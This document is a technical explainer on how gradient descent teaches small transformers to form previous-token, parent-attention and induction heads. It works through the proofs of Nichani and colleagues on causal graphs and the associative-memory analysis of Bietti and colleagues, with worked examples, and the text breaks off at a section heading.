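# How gradient descent teaches transformers to attend by position and to parent tokens: the theory and its tests

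## Attention scores, training tasks and the simplified models

A transformer is a type of neural network that takes a sequence of symbols (tokens) and predicts which token comes next. Nearly all large language models are transformers. At every position, a transformer's attention heads each form a weighted average over that position and the earlier ones and pass the result on. Some simple kinds of head appear repeatedly in trained models. A previous-token head puts nearly all its weight on the token one position back. Other heads put their weight on a parent token, the earlier token on which the current one directly depends. Heads learn this behaviour through gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights in small steps to reduce its prediction error. Since 2023, researchers have tried to explain how, mostly by proving theorems about very small transformers and artificial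 data.

### How a head computes its weights

Tokens come from a finite vocabulary and may be words, word fragments or single characters. The model gives each token a vector, its embedding, and adds a positional embedding, a second vector that depends only on where the token stands. Write wᵢ for the embedding of the token at position i and pᵢ for the positional embedding, so that wᵢ + pᵢ enters the first layer. For each pair of positions the head computes a score:

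s(i, j) = (wᵢ + pᵢ)ᵀ A (wⱼ + pⱼ)

Here i is the attending position, j the attended one and A a trained matrix. Working transformers build A as the product of a query matrix and a key matrix, and divide the score by a constant. A causal mask sets the score to minus infinity whenever j comes after i, so no position can attend to a later one. The softmax function then exponentiates each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, which gives nonnegative weights that sum to 1. The head averages the attended vectors with these weights, and the layer adds a linear transformation of the average to the vector at position i. Interpretability researchers call this running vector the residual stream.

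Since both sides of the score are sums, multiplying out gives four parts:

s(i, j) = wᵢᵀA wⱼ + wᵢᵀA pⱼ + pᵢᵀA wⱼ + pᵢᵀA pⱼ

These are the token-token, token-position, position-token and position-position parts. *Rethinking Positional Encoding in Language Pre-training* (Ke, He and Liu, 2020) wrote out this expansion and plotted the four parts for a trained BERT model, a text encoder without the causal mask. The token-position and position-token parts looked nearly uniform. *DeBERTa* (2020) uses the same split, with names such as content-to-content and content-to-position.

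A previous-token head needs only the last part, the position-position block. If pᵢᵀA pⱼ equals a constant c when j = i − 1 and zero otherwise, and the other three parts are zero, the weight on the previous token is eᶜ / (eᶜ + i − 1), whatever the tokens are. At position 100, this weight is 0.60 for c = 5 and more than 0.995 for c = 10. Laid out as a grid with a row for each attending position, the block has one stripe just below the diagonal. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, found this stripe when they trained an ordinary two-layer, attention-only transformer with 32 tokens and 32 positions on a lookup task. The subdiagonal of the position-position block dominated the first layer's scores. Earlier work in computer vision also isolated this block. Jelassi, Sander and Li (2022), in *Vision Transformers provably learn spatial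 structure*, proved that gradient descent on a simplified image model with position-only attention recovers which image patches belong together.

Many models use relative positions, where only the lag i − j matters. According to Ke and colleagues, the language model T5 adds one learned number per lag to the token-token score. In *Unveiling Induction Heads*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2024) drop the token part from their first layer. Each head has one learned number for every lag in a fixed window, and a softmax over those numbers gives the weights. A previous-token head needs just one large number, at lag 1. For a sequence of 100 tokens, the full position-position block has 5,050 usable entries under the causal mask, while the relative version has at most 100. The relative version is less flexible, though. If position 5 depends on position 4 (lag 1) and position 6 depends on position 3 (lag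 3), no single set of lag numbers puts the largest weight on both parents.

### The two-layer induction circuit

Copying the previous token forward is of little use until a later layer does something with the copy. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues described the main use in 2021, in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, published in the Transformer Circuits Thread. Take the sequence A B C A. The natural guess for the next token is B, because B followed A before. After a previous-token head has acted in the first layer, the positions hold the following:

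| Position | Own token | Token copied from one back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | – |
| 2 | B | A |
| 3 | C | B |
| 4 | A | C |

Position 1 has no predecessor, but this hardly matters in long sequences. At position 4, the second-layer head, called the induction head, compares its own token, A, with the copied token at each earlier position and finds a match at position 2. It then takes position 2's own token, B, which the output layer turns into the prediction. If A has occurred several times before, the head averages over the tokens that followed those occurrences. *How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) proves that two layers with one head each suffice, in a construction whose first layer needs no token matching and whose second layer needs no positional information.

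Trained heads are a little messier than idealized ones. In the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues analyzed, the first-layer head attended mainly to the previous token, but also somewhat to the current token and the token two positions back. They also found many induction heads in large models, built on previous-token heads in the same way.

Without the first layer, the second cannot tell which token followed the earlier A. In the sequence A B C D A, position 2 holds only the embeddings of B and of the position itself, and neither contains information about A. In C B A D A, B is also at position 2 and the final A at position 5, so a head working on the raw embeddings gives B the same score in both sequences, although B is the right answer only in the first.

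*One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) shows that one layer can get round this by combining the averages of many heads only if the product of head count, embedding dimension and numerical precision grows in proportion to the sequence length. The proof uses a problem in which Alice holds k bits and Bob wants one of them, but only Bob knows which. Any single message from Alice that always lets Bob recover the right bit must be at least k bits long. Alice's bits can fill every second position of a sequence, with a marker just before the bit Bob wants and the same marker repeated at the end. A transformer that solves the induction task then outputs that bit. In a one-layer model, Alice's tokens influence the final output only through one weighted sum and one normalising constant per head. Alice could send these numbers as her message,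 so together they must take up at least k bits, and k grows in proportion to the sequence length. Two layers need only a fixed number of heads, a fixed dimension and precision that grows logarithmically with the sequence length. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) extends this two-layer result by showing that two layers can represent the corresponding circuit for Markov chains of any order.

### Three families of training data

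The artificial tasks all combine something that stays the same in every sequence, which the network can store in its weights, with something that changes with each sequence, which the network has to work out from the context.

*In-context Markov chains.* In a Markov chain, each token depends only on the one before it, according to a table of transition probabilities. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) draw a new random table for every sequence, usually with two or three possible tokens. To predict what follows A, a near-optimal model counts how often each token has followed A so far, adds one to each count and divides by the new total. With three possible tokens, if B has followed A five times out of eight, the estimate for B is 6/11. The lag is always 1, so a previous-token head is useful in every sequence, but the model has to count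 the transitions again in each one.

*Sequences from a causal graph.* Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024), in *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*, replace the chain with a fixed graph of arrows from earlier to later positions. Each sequence gets its own random transition table. The generator draws a token with a parent from the table row for that parent, and a token without one from the long-run distribution of the chain that the table defines. The final token is uniformly random, and the model must predict its successor. If every position after the first has the previous position as its parent, the task reduces to the in-context Markov chain. If the arrows run only from each odd position to the next even one, the sequence is a list of question-answer pairs. When they trained two-layer networks on the question-answer version, with a vocabulary of 10 tokens and 20 positions,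 the first layer's position-position block converged to the graph's adjacency matrix. Their main theorem covers graphs in which each position has at most one parent.

*Bigram text with trigger tokens.* *Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues, 2023) uses a set-up closer to language. The base text follows bigram statistics (how often one character follows another) from a small Shakespeare corpus with 65 distinct characters. In each sequence, though, a few trigger characters each have a single follower, drawn afresh for that sequence. For example, "a" may always be followed by "b" in one sequence and by another character in the next. The network must store the ordinary bigrams in its weights and infer the trigger pairs from context. When the trigger characters stayed the same throughout training, two-layer networks predicted the followers with over 99% accuracy after their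 first occurrence, compared with about 55% for one-layer networks. A gap is expected from the one-layer argument, though the theorem does not predict its size.

### Gradient descent through a softmax

Gradient descent estimates how the loss, a measure of prediction error, would change if each weight increased slightly, then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Most of the proofs use the population loss, which is averaged over the whole data distribution as if training data were unlimited. This removes sampling noise and overfitting. Many proofs also take the limit as the step size goes to zero, where training follows a differential equation called gradient flow.

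To change a head's scores, the gradient has to pass through the softmax. Let a be the vector of attention weights at one position. Raising score j slightly changes weight j at the rate aⱼ(1 − aⱼ) and any other weight i at the rate −aᵢaⱼ. Together these rates form the softmax Jacobian, diag(a) − a aᵀ. For three positions with weights a = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) it is:

```
 0.25  -0.15  -0.10
-0.15   0.21  -0.06
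-0.10  -0.06   0.16
```

Every row of the softmax Jacobian sums to zero, because raising all the scores equally leaves the attention weights unchanged. Let aᵢ be the attention weight on position i, and let gᵢ be the rate at which increasing that weight would lower the loss. Gradient descent changes score i in proportion to aᵢ(gᵢ − ḡ), where ḡ is the average of g under the current weights. A score rises only if its position is more useful than the weighted average of the positions the head currently attends to.

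If only the third position helps, so that g = (0, 0, 1), the push in the example is (−0.10, −0.06, 0.16). From uniform weights of one third each, it is (−0.11, −0.11, 0.22). From the lopsided weights (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), the push on the third score is only 0.0099, less than a twentieth of the uniform case. A head can therefore respond faster to a useful position if it starts out uniform than if it already concentrates on the wrong position. The remaining step is to find g for a given task. For their task, Nichani and colleagues use an argument about mutual information to show that g is largest at the parent.

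### What the small models leave out

Most of the proofs merge the query and key matrices into the single matrix A. When the matrices are separate, the gradient of each contains the other as a factor, so both learn slowly if the initial weights are small. A narrow head also limits the rank of their product. Merging removes both effects. Bietti and colleagues do something similar by fixing the query matrix to the identity, and acknowledge that this alters the gradient dynamics. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) partly justifies merging by showing that, in a wide enough model, random merged and random separate matrices give the same distribution over attention patterns. This result describes the model before it sees data, so it does not establish how fast the two versions learn.

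Embeddings are usually one-hot (a separate coordinate for every token and position) or random and frozen, so the model doesn't learn representations. One-hot vectors also rule out interference between tokens, while random vectors in d dimensions still overlap by roughly 1/√d. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) still uses fixed embeddings.

Most of the simplified models also omit multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the feed-forward blocks that process each position separately between attention layers. Muşat and colleagues reasonably call MLPs neither necessary nor useful for their lookup task, but Elhage and colleagues note that MLPs hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Chen and colleagues, by contrast, keep a feed-forward layer and use it to select the relevant parents.

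Finally, the disentangled transformer appends each layer's output to the residual stream as new coordinates, rather than adding it to the existing vector, where it may overlap with what is already there. With a vocabulary of 10 tokens, 20 positions and one head per layer, the vector grows from 30 entries to 60 after the first layer and 120 after the second. Because the outputs stay separate, each block of a weight matrix has a readable meaning. Nichani and colleagues prove that this architecture can compute the same functions as an ordinary attention-only transformer, but gradient descent may still train the two differently.

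They then simplify the model once more before their main theorem, and this step probably matters most. In trained disentangled networks only three blocks grew large, so they set everything else to zero in advance, fix the output block, and train only the position-position block in the first layer and a token-token block in the second. The proof therefore explains how the right entries grow within the position-position block, but assumes that the first layer uses this block and none of its other three.

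### Two kinds of jump

Researchers use "phase transition" for two different events in these models. One is a sudden change over the steps of a single training run. In the experiments of Edelman and colleagues, the loss falls, stays almost flat for a long stretch and then drops again as the induction circuit forms. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) reports that a drop in loss also coincides with the circuit's formation on another task, where accuracy reached 99.99% after the drop. Such a change can happen even if every step uses fresh data.

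A different kind of jump appears when results are plotted against the number of training examples, where each point represents a different dataset with its own best solution. *A Phase Transition between Positional and Semantic Learning in a Solvable Model* (Cui, Behrens and colleagues, 2024) calculates which attention pattern gives the lowest training loss when the number of examples n grows in proportion to the embedding dimension d. As n/d passes a critical value, the best solution switches from attention by position to attention by content. Lavie and colleagues study the copying step alone, in a one-layer network whose target at each position is the previous token. With softmax attention, the most probable pattern jumps from uniform averaging to copying at about 300 training sequences in their main example.

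Neither calculation gives the number of steps an optimiser needs, and Lavie and colleagues separate the best pattern from whether training reaches it. They also warn that formulas for how long a head takes to appear cannot distinguish a true discontinuity from a crossover, which is a fast but smooth change. Proofs based on the population loss have no dataset size to vary, so any jump they describe occurs over training time.

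## How the gradient picks out a token's parent

A head shifts its attention towards positions that are more useful than its current average, so explaining why it settles on the parent requires knowing how useful each position is. Nichani and colleagues worked this out for causal graphs with at most one parent per position.

### The reduced model and its starting point

The reduced model has two trained matrices. For sequences of length T, A₁ is the first layer's position-position block, a T × T table of scores. For an alphabet of S tokens, A₂ is an S × S table that compares tokens in the second layer. Write tᵢ for the token at position i and x for the final token, whose successor the model must predict. The prediction takes three steps:

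1. A softmax over row i of A₁ gives position i its first-layer weights a(i, j) on the positions j from 1 to i.
2. In the second layer, position i gets the score Σⱼ a(i, j) A₂(tⱼ, x), and a softmax over all T positions turns these scores into weights.
3. The predicted probability of a token y is the total second-layer weight on the positions that hold y.

Suppose each row of A₁ has one large entry, at the parent, and A₂ is a large multiple of the identity matrix. Then the final token attends to exactly those positions whose parent was x, and the model predicts from the tokens at those positions. For a Markov chain, this is the induction circuit.

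A₁ starts at zero, so in the first layer each position attends equally to itself and all earlier positions. A₂ starts at β₀ times the identity, where β₀ is positive but tiny (at most of order T^(−3/2) for a Markov chain). The second-layer score of position i is β₀z(i), where z(i) is the share of position i's first-layer attention that falls on copies of x. Because β₀ is so small, second-layer attention is almost uniform too, and the model predicts each token roughly in proportion to its frequency in the sequence.

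Training runs in two stages, both on the population loss. The first stage changes only A₁, and the second freezes A₁ and changes only A₂. The loss adds a small constant to every predicted probability, because a token that never occurs in the sequence would otherwise get probability zero and make the loss infinite.

### From the loss to a score for each pair of positions

For tiny β₀ the second-layer softmax is nearly linear, and the weight on position i is approximately

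(1/T) · [1 + β₀(z(i) − z̄)]

where z̄ is the average of z over all positions. Now raise a(i, j) slightly. This affects z(i) only if tⱼ is a copy of the final token x. If it is, position i gains some second-layer weight and every position gives up a little to pay for it. The predicted probability of y therefore changes in proportion to

(β₀/T) · (1[tᵢ = y] − m(y))

where 1[tᵢ = y] is 1 if position i holds y and 0 otherwise, and m(y) is the frequency of y in the sequence.

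The cross-entropy loss is −Σ π(y | x) log f(y), summed over y, where π(y | x) is the true probability that y follows x and f(y) is the model's prediction. Differentiating the logarithm multiplies each change by π(y | x)/f(y). At this stage f(y) is still close to m(y), which in a long sequence approaches μ(y), the long-run frequency of y in the chain. Adding up over y, the loss falls at the rate

(β₀/T) · [π(tᵢ | tⱼ)/μ(tᵢ) − 1]

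whenever x matches tⱼ. The final token is uniformly random, so this happens once in S sequences. Averaged over sequences and transition tables, the rate is β₀/(ST) times

g(i, j) = E[π(tᵢ | tⱼ) / μ(tᵢ)] − 1.

The score g(i, j) is the average, minus one, of a ratio from the transition table: how probable tᵢ would be if position j were its parent, divided by how probable tᵢ is in general. Intuitively, attending from i to j helps if the pair would make a good example of a transition, because the second layer later uses such pairs as examples of what follows x.

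The factor β₀/(ST) is the same for all pairs, so which position gains depends only on g. Since g depends on the data but not on A₁, the scores stay fixed while the first layer trains, as long as the second layer stays nearly uniform. In a chain, this holds up to errors of order 1/√T. Stage one is therefore tractable over many steps, not just the first.

### Why the parent scores highest

Chi-squared mutual information compares the joint probabilities of two random variables with what they would be under independence:

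I(Y; Z) = Σ P(y, z)² / (P(y)P(z)) − 1

It is zero exactly when Y and Z are independent. If j is the parent of i, the pair (x, y) occurs there with probability μ(x)π(y | x). Substituting this into g gives

g(i, parent) = E[Σ μ(x) π(y | x)² / μ(y)] − 1

with the sum over all pairs of tokens and the expectation over transition tables. This is precisely the chi-squared mutual information between a token and its parent, for a known transition table, averaged over the tables.

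For any other position, g mixes two different things. It uses the transition table π, which describes parents and children, but averages over pairs from positions i and j, which are not parent and child. Write P(x, y) for the probability that position j holds x while position i holds y, and split each term of the sum into a product uv, with

u = π(y | x)√(μ(x)/μ(y)) and v = P(x, y)/√(μ(x)μ(y)).

Since uv is never more than (u² + v²)/2, the Cauchy-Schwarz step in the proof gives

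g(i, j) ≤ ½ I(tᵢ; parent) + ½ I(tᵢ; tⱼ).

It remains to show that tⱼ carries no more information about tᵢ than the parent does. By the data processing inequality, two variables related only through an intermediate share no more information with each other than either shares with the intermediate. Because each position has at most one parent, every route through the graph from i to an earlier position passes through i's parent. This is true even for a sibling, which shares the parent but has no arrow to i, as well as for a grandparent. So I(tᵢ; tⱼ) is at most I(tᵢ; parent), and g(i, j) is at most g(i, parent).

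The proof also needs a gap between the parent and every other position, because a tie would not be enough to train on. It assumes that every transition probability exceeds γ/S for some γ > 0. Any two rows of the transition table then overlap by at least γ, so each extra arrow between two positions multiplies their mutual information by at most 1 − γ. Combined with a lower bound on the dependence between parent and child, this implies that the parent's mutual information with the child exceeds that of every other position by at least γ³/(2S).

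From a uniform start, the parent's entry in each row of A₁ grows fastest. This also raises the parent's attention weight, which widens the gap further under the softmax. The proof bounds the length of stage one by a multiple of T² log T divided by the product of β₀ and the learning rate. One factor of T comes from the 1/T in the gradient, and the other from the parent's starting weight, which may be as low as 1/T. By the end of the stage, every token with a parent attends to it with weight at least 1 − O(1/T).

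### A two-state example

Take a chain with two states that stays where it is with probability 0.8 and switches with probability 0.2. Both states have long-run frequency 0.5. The ratio π(y | x)/μ(y) is 1.6 if the two tokens match and 0.4 if they differ. One position back, tokens match 80% of the time, so g = 0.8 × 1.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 − 1 = 0.36. The other lags follow in the same way:

| Lag | Probability that the tokens match | Score g | Chi-squared mutual information |
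|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the token itself) | 1 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 1 (the parent) | 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.216 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.608 | 0.13 | 0.047 |

The pattern is r^(k+1), where k is the lag and r = 0.6 is the second eigenvalue of the transition matrix, which measures how slowly the influence of the chain's current state fades. The formula holds for every two-state chain because such chains are reversible, meaning that μ(x)π(y | x) = μ(y)π(x | y). With this substitution, the sum in g becomes the trace of the transition matrix raised to the power k + 1. That power has eigenvalues 1 and r^(k+1), so subtracting 1 from the trace leaves r^(k+1). The mutual information falls faster, as r^(2k), and agrees with g only at the parent.

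Suppose a head can attend to lags 1, 2 and 3 and starts with a weight of one third on each. The average score is 0.235, so gradient descent changes the three attention scores in proportion to 0.042, −0.006 and −0.035. The attention score for lag 2 falls even though its token is informative, because that token is less useful than the average of the three.

For positive r, the parent's lead over lag 2 is r²(1 − r). The lead approaches 0 as r approaches 0, where tokens hardly depend on their parents, and as r approaches 1, where the chain changes so rarely that the grandparent predicts the token nearly as well as the parent does. The lead is largest at r = 2/3, so the example, with a lead of 0.144, is close to the most favourable case. The general bound γ³/(2S) guarantees a lead of only about 0.016 for this chain.

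However, the causal mask also lets a token attend to itself, at lag 0. The data processing inequality does not rule this out, since nothing is more informative about a token than the token itself. In this chain, a head trained by the same rule would attend to its own position, because g is 0.6 at lag 0 and 0.36 at lag 1. The theorem excludes this case by an assumption about the mix of chains. The value g(i, i) is the average of Σ π(x | x) − 1 over the chains, so it is zero if a token follows itself with probability 1/S on average. Mixing in equally many chains with r = −0.6 would make g(i, i) zero and keep the lag 1 value at 0.36.

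### Tokens without a parent, and the Chow-Liu algorithm

Given the transition table, a token without a parent is independent of everything before it. The pair (x, y) then has probability μ(x)μ(y), so the average ratio is 1 and g is zero for every earlier position. Under the same assumption about the mix of chains, g is also zero for the token's own position. Because g is the same at every position, the attention stays uniform.

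This is only approximately true in a finite sequence, because small errors in the gradient can add up over many steps. For a graph such as a chain or a list of question-answer pairs, the bounds guarantee near-uniform attention only for parentless tokens more than roughly √T log T positions from the start. The proof treats earlier parentless tokens as too few to matter.

Stage one closely resembles a method Chow and Liu published in 1968 for finding the best tree-shaped approximation to a joint distribution. Their method computes the mutual information between every pair of variables, then keeps the tree whose edges have the largest total. If the order of the variables is known, as in a token sequence, each variable's parent is the earlier variable with which it shares the most information, or it has no parent if it shares none with any of them. Nichani and colleagues describe gradient descent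 as mimicking this procedure row by row.

The resemblance is inexact because g differs from the mutual information at positions other than the parent. In the two-state example, gradient descent still picks the parent, but the parent's lead over lag 2 is only 0.144 in g, compared with 0.23 in mutual information.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Directed Acyclic Graphs via Kernel-Guided Mutual Information*, turn the analogy into a training objective. In its single-parent form, the objective multiplies each attention weight by the mutual information of the two positions and adds up the products. The sum is largest when every token attends only to its parent. They mainly study graphs in which a token can have several parents. They also allow measures of dependence other than chi-squared, and find that training is faster when the measure puts a larger gap between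 the parent and the other positions, so chi-squared may not be the best choice. But their procedure estimates the dependence between tokens beforehand and supplies the estimates to the attention layer. In the proof of Nichani and colleagues, the measure isn't chosen but arises from ordinary next-token prediction, so the newer result shouldn't be read as a stronger version of the older one.

### Stage two and the loss bound

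Once A₁ points to the parents, stage two sharpens the comparison in the second layer. If the prior over transition tables is symmetric across tokens, the gradient is too, and A₂ remains a multiple β of the identity plus a constant. The constant doesn't affect the softmax, so only β matters. A position whose parent matches the final token gets e^β times the attention weight of one whose parent does not.

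In a long sequence where every token has a parent, the prediction is a mixture:

f(y) = w π(y | x) + (1 − w) μ(y), with w = (e^β − 1)μ(x) / [1 + (e^β − 1)μ(x)].

At β = 0 the model predicts long-run frequencies, and as β grows its predictions approach the true transition probabilities. In the two-state chain, the predicted probability of staying in the same state is 0.50 at β = 0, 0.64 at β = 1, 0.77 at β = 3 and 0.796 at β = 5. The true value is 0.8. Parentless tokens add some noise, but their weight grows only as e^(βμ(x)), so the matching positions outweigh them as β increases.

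The gradient on β is again close to a measure of dependence between parent and child, but the convex function that defines this measure now changes with β. The gradient stays positive, though its guaranteed size shrinks as e^(−2β). Nichani and colleagues follow it until β reaches a small multiple of log T_eff, where T_eff is the effective sequence length. Beyond that point, their bounds on the sampling error no longer rule out a negative gradient.

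T_eff estimates how many independent observations a sequence contains. The graph splits into separate trees, and T_eff is T divided by the largest number of leaves (positions without children) in any one tree. A Markov chain has one leaf, as does each question-answer pair, so T_eff = T in both cases. If position 1 is the parent of nearly all the others, T_eff is close to 1 and the theorem gives no useful guarantee. This is appropriate because the whole sequence then consists of draws from one row of the transition table and contains no evidence about the other rows. T_eff can also be too low. If every non-leaf position has two children, about half of the positions are leaves and T_eff is about 2 at any length, even though distant branches are almost independent when dependence fades quickly along the chain.

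The main theorem bounds the gap between the final loss and the best possible loss by a constant times log T / T_eff^(cγ), for some fixed c > 0. The best possible loss is the average entropy of the next token when the transition table is known. The bound is a real asymptotic guarantee for long sequences, but it is numerically very weak because the proof gives an exponent of γ/24, with γ below 1. Ignoring the logarithm, halving the bound would take a sequence more than 2²⁴, or about 17 million, times as long.

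A companion theorem covers transition tables unlike any in training. If all entries of a new table exceed γ/S, then with probability at least 0.99 over the sequence, the error in every predicted probability satisfies the same kind of bound. This works because the weights store no transition probabilities. A₁ holds positions and A₂ tests whether two tokens are equal, so the model gets the table from the context. The weights do store the graph, however, so a model trained on lag 1 would collect the wrong pairs from sequences in which the parent is at lag 2.

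Both theorems use the population loss. For finite data, Nichani and colleagues sketch an extension in which stage one succeeds with high probability once the number of training sequences exceeds a multiple of T_eff log T. Tokens are not exactly interchangeable in a random sample, so A₂ no longer reduces to one number, and the sketch replaces stage two with a single large step on fresh data.

In 2025, *What One Cannot, Two Can* extended the two-stage argument to relative positions for first-order Markov chains. The first layer has one trainable number per lag instead of a full position-position block, and the second has a single trainable multiplier. The loss bound has the same form, log(T + 1)/(T + 1)^(cγ). The architecture is closer to models in use, but training is still staged, and the proof assumes that the remaining parts, including the MLP, already work as needed.

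### What each assumption does

The theorem requires every transition probability to exceed γ/S. This keeps the ratio π/μ bounded on rare tokens and creates the gap between the parent and the other candidates. Without it, another token can tie with the parent. For example, a two-state chain that always switches produces ABABAB, where the tokens one and three positions back are always identical, so no statistic of the data can identify the parent. The bound also excludes tasks where each question has exactly one possible answer, since the other answers then have probability zero. Nichani and colleagues use such a task to motivate their set-up, but the theorem does not strictly cover it.

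**The chain must not mix completely in one step.** The rows of the table must differ from the long-run distribution by a minimum amount. The chain can still mix quickly, as long as its next state depends on its current one. If all rows were equal, a token would be independent of its parent, g would be zero everywhere and A₁ would stay uniform. Token frequencies would then be the best prediction anyway. Mixing that is too slow is also a problem, because successive tokens add little new evidence, but the lower bound on transitions prevents this.

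The proof assumes a symmetric prior, meaning that relabelling the tokens doesn't change the distribution of transition tables. The analysis of stage two uses this symmetry to reduce A₂ to one number. With an asymmetric prior, the entries of A₂ could grow at different rates, and the proof would have to track all S² of them. The current argument would then fail, though the transformer might still learn.

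The **constant mean** condition says that the average transition table must be uniform, with 1/S in every entry. This condition brings the score of a token's own position to zero. If tokens tended to repeat in most training sequences, a token could gain more from attending to itself than to its parent, as in the two-state example, and parentless tokens would also come to attend to themselves.

**The sequence must be much longer than the alphabet.** T_eff must exceed some polynomial in S and 1/γ, and at least a fraction γ of the positions must have a parent. The derivation replaced the frequencies in the sequence with long-run frequencies, which introduces an error of order 1/√T_eff. If that error exceeds the parent's lead, the gradient may pick out the wrong position. With an alphabet of ten tokens and γ = 0.4, the guaranteed lead is 0.0032, and 1/√T_eff falls below this only when T_eff exceeds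 about 98,000, ignoring constant factors. Bietti and colleagues work in the opposite regime, with an alphabet much larger than the context.

The starting point matters at least as much as any of these conditions. Although β₀ is tiny, a second layer that starts at β₀ times the identity already gives higher scores to positions that have attended to copies of the final token. The whole first-layer gradient is proportional to β₀, so it would vanish if A₂ started at 0. If A₂ started at a small negative multiple of the identity, the gradient would change sign and the parent's score would fall fastest. The theorem therefore shows that the first layer learns to attend to parents if the second layer already makes the right comparison. It does not explain how the second layer learns to make that comparison, which the associative-memory analysis of Bietti and colleagues addresses.

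### Training all the blocks

In their experiments, Nichani and colleagues trained every block of a two-layer disentangled transformer together instead of in stages, and started all matrices at zero instead of using the aligned start. With 10 tokens and 20 positions, training took 2¹⁷ (about 131,000) steps with 1,024 sequences per batch.

The three blocks that grew large contain only 600 of the 5,700 weights in the two attention matrices and the output matrix. The position-position block learned the graph. The second-layer block that compares a token with the copied parent approached the identity, as did the output block that reads off the attended token. The same pattern appeared for a Markov chain, for question-answer pairs and for a random graph. This supports setting all the other weights to zero, and it shows that, at least at this scale, the model can learn without the aligned start,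 which serves to simplify the proof.

These runs were also well outside the conditions of the theorem. Their length of 20 was far below 98,000. The rows of the transition tables were drawn from a Dirichlet distribution (a standard way to draw random probabilities) with parameter 0.1, which makes about half of all transition probabilities smaller than 0.001. The assumptions seem far stricter than learning requires, though the experiments don't show which of them could be dropped.

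To test this more quantitatively, Nichani and colleagues drew 20 random graphs on 20 positions, with an alphabet of 3. Each position had no parent with probability one half; otherwise, its parent was a random earlier position. On average across the graphs, 0.837 of a token's first-layer attention went to its parent, with a standard deviation of 0.054. With uniform attention, the parent would have received about 0.14.

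They also trained a more standard transformer, with random fixed embeddings in 30 dimensions and an MLP between the attention layers. Its average first-layer attention again approximated the causal graph. But on the random graph, tokens without a parent attended mostly to the first token of the sequence, whereas the theory predicts uniform attention.

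## Previous-token attention as an associative memory

The theorem on causal graphs starts from a second layer that already compares tokens correctly. A year earlier, Bietti and colleagues had studied how gradient descent could produce this comparison. They found that on their trigger-token task, a network learns the induction circuit from the top down, starting with the output weights and ending with the previous-token head. They explain this by treating each weight matrix as an associative memory, a sum of terms that each link one input vector to one output vector.

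### Storing pairs in a matrix

Suppose every token and every position has its own random vector with d entries, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/d. The dot product of each vector with itself is close to 1, while the dot product of two different vectors is typically about 1/√d in magnitude. That is 0.09 for d = 128 and 0.01 for d = 10,000, so the vectors are nearly orthogonal when d is large.

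A matrix can then store pairs of vectors as a sum of outer products:

W = Σ αᵢ vᵢuᵢᵀ

Multiplying W by uᵢ gives roughly αᵢvᵢ, because uᵢ barely overlaps with the other input vectors. The score vᵢᵀWuᵢ is therefore close to αᵢ, while a pair that is not in the sum scores close to 0.

A previous-token head needs a memory that links each position to the one before it:

K₁ = Σ pₜpₜ₋₁ᵀ, summed over t from 2 to T

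When K₁ is the first layer's score matrix, position i gives a score near 1 to position i − 1 and near 0 to all others. The token embeddings hardly matter, since they are nearly orthogonal to every vector in K₁. For 256 positions and d = 128, the matrix holds 255 pairs, about twice as many as there are dimensions. Overlaps between the vectors add noise with a standard deviation of about 0.18 to the score of a wrong pair, but most positions still give their predecessor the highest score. At position 100, a score of 1 gives the previous token an attention weight of only 0.027, so training must also scale K₁ up to concentrate attention there.

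The rest of the induction circuit has the same form. When the first-layer head copies a token a, it multiplies the embedding w(a) by a random matrix R₁. The result is nearly orthogonal to w(a), so one position can hold its own token and a copy of the previous one without mixing them up. The second-layer head similarly multiplies whatever it attends to by a random matrix R₂. Write u(a) for the output vector of token a, whose dot product with the final representation is the score of a as the next token. The circuit then needs three memories:

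| Matrix | Stored pairs | Role in the sequence A B … A |
|---|---|---|
| First-layer key matrix K₁ | pₜ with pₜ₋₁ | The position of B attends to the first A and copies it |
| Second-layer key matrix K₂ | w(a) with R₁w(a), for each trigger a | The last A attends to the position that holds a copied A |
| Output matrix O₂ | u(a) with R₂w(a), for each token a | The attended B raises the predicted probability of B |

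These memories are linear, so they act on each part of a summed input separately. They can therefore filter out irrelevant parts, but they cannot map a combination of two tokens to a vector unrelated to what each token produces alone. That requires a nonlinear layer, such as an MLP.

### What a gradient step stores

Gradient descent produces outer products of this kind by itself. Take the simplest case, where a model predicts y from a single token z with the scores u(k)ᵀWw(z). The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

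∇L = Σₖ E[(p̂(k | z) − p(k | z)) u(k)w(z)ᵀ]

where p̂ is the model's probability and p the true one. A descent step subtracts this, so it strengthens the pair (z, k) if the model underestimates k after z and weakens the pair if the model overestimates it. After any number of steps, W is a multiple of its starting value plus a weighted sum of outer products. A random starting value adds almost nothing to any particular score.

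Inputs inside a transformer are usually sums, such as a token embedding plus a positional embedding, or an attention layer's average over a whole sequence. The second lemma of Bietti and colleagues covers an arbitrary input vector x. For S equally likely labels and W = 0, one step with learning rate η gives

W = (η/S) Σₖ u(k)(μₖ − μ̄)ᵀ

where μₖ is the average input when the label is k and μ̄ is the average over all inputs. Any part of x whose average does not depend on the label appears equally in μₖ and μ̄, and cancels.

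Their example is an input x = w(y) + pₜ, where y is the label and t is a random position that has nothing to do with it. Let p̄ be the average positional embedding and w̄ the average token embedding. Then μₖ = w(k) + p̄ and μ̄ = w̄ + p̄, so that

W = (η/S) Σₖ u(k)(w(k) − w̄)ᵀ

The positional embeddings have cancelled out. For a new input w(y) + pₜ, the correct label scores (η/S)(1 − 1/S) and every other label scores −η/S², apart from noise due to overlaps. With 65 labels, the correct one scores 64η/65² and each of the others scores −η/65². A single step therefore yields an almost perfect classifier, even though every training input contained a position. The cancellation depends on plentiful data. With only one example per label, μₖ would contain that example's position at full strength, and the step would store the position as strongly as the token.

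### Three steps, from the output down

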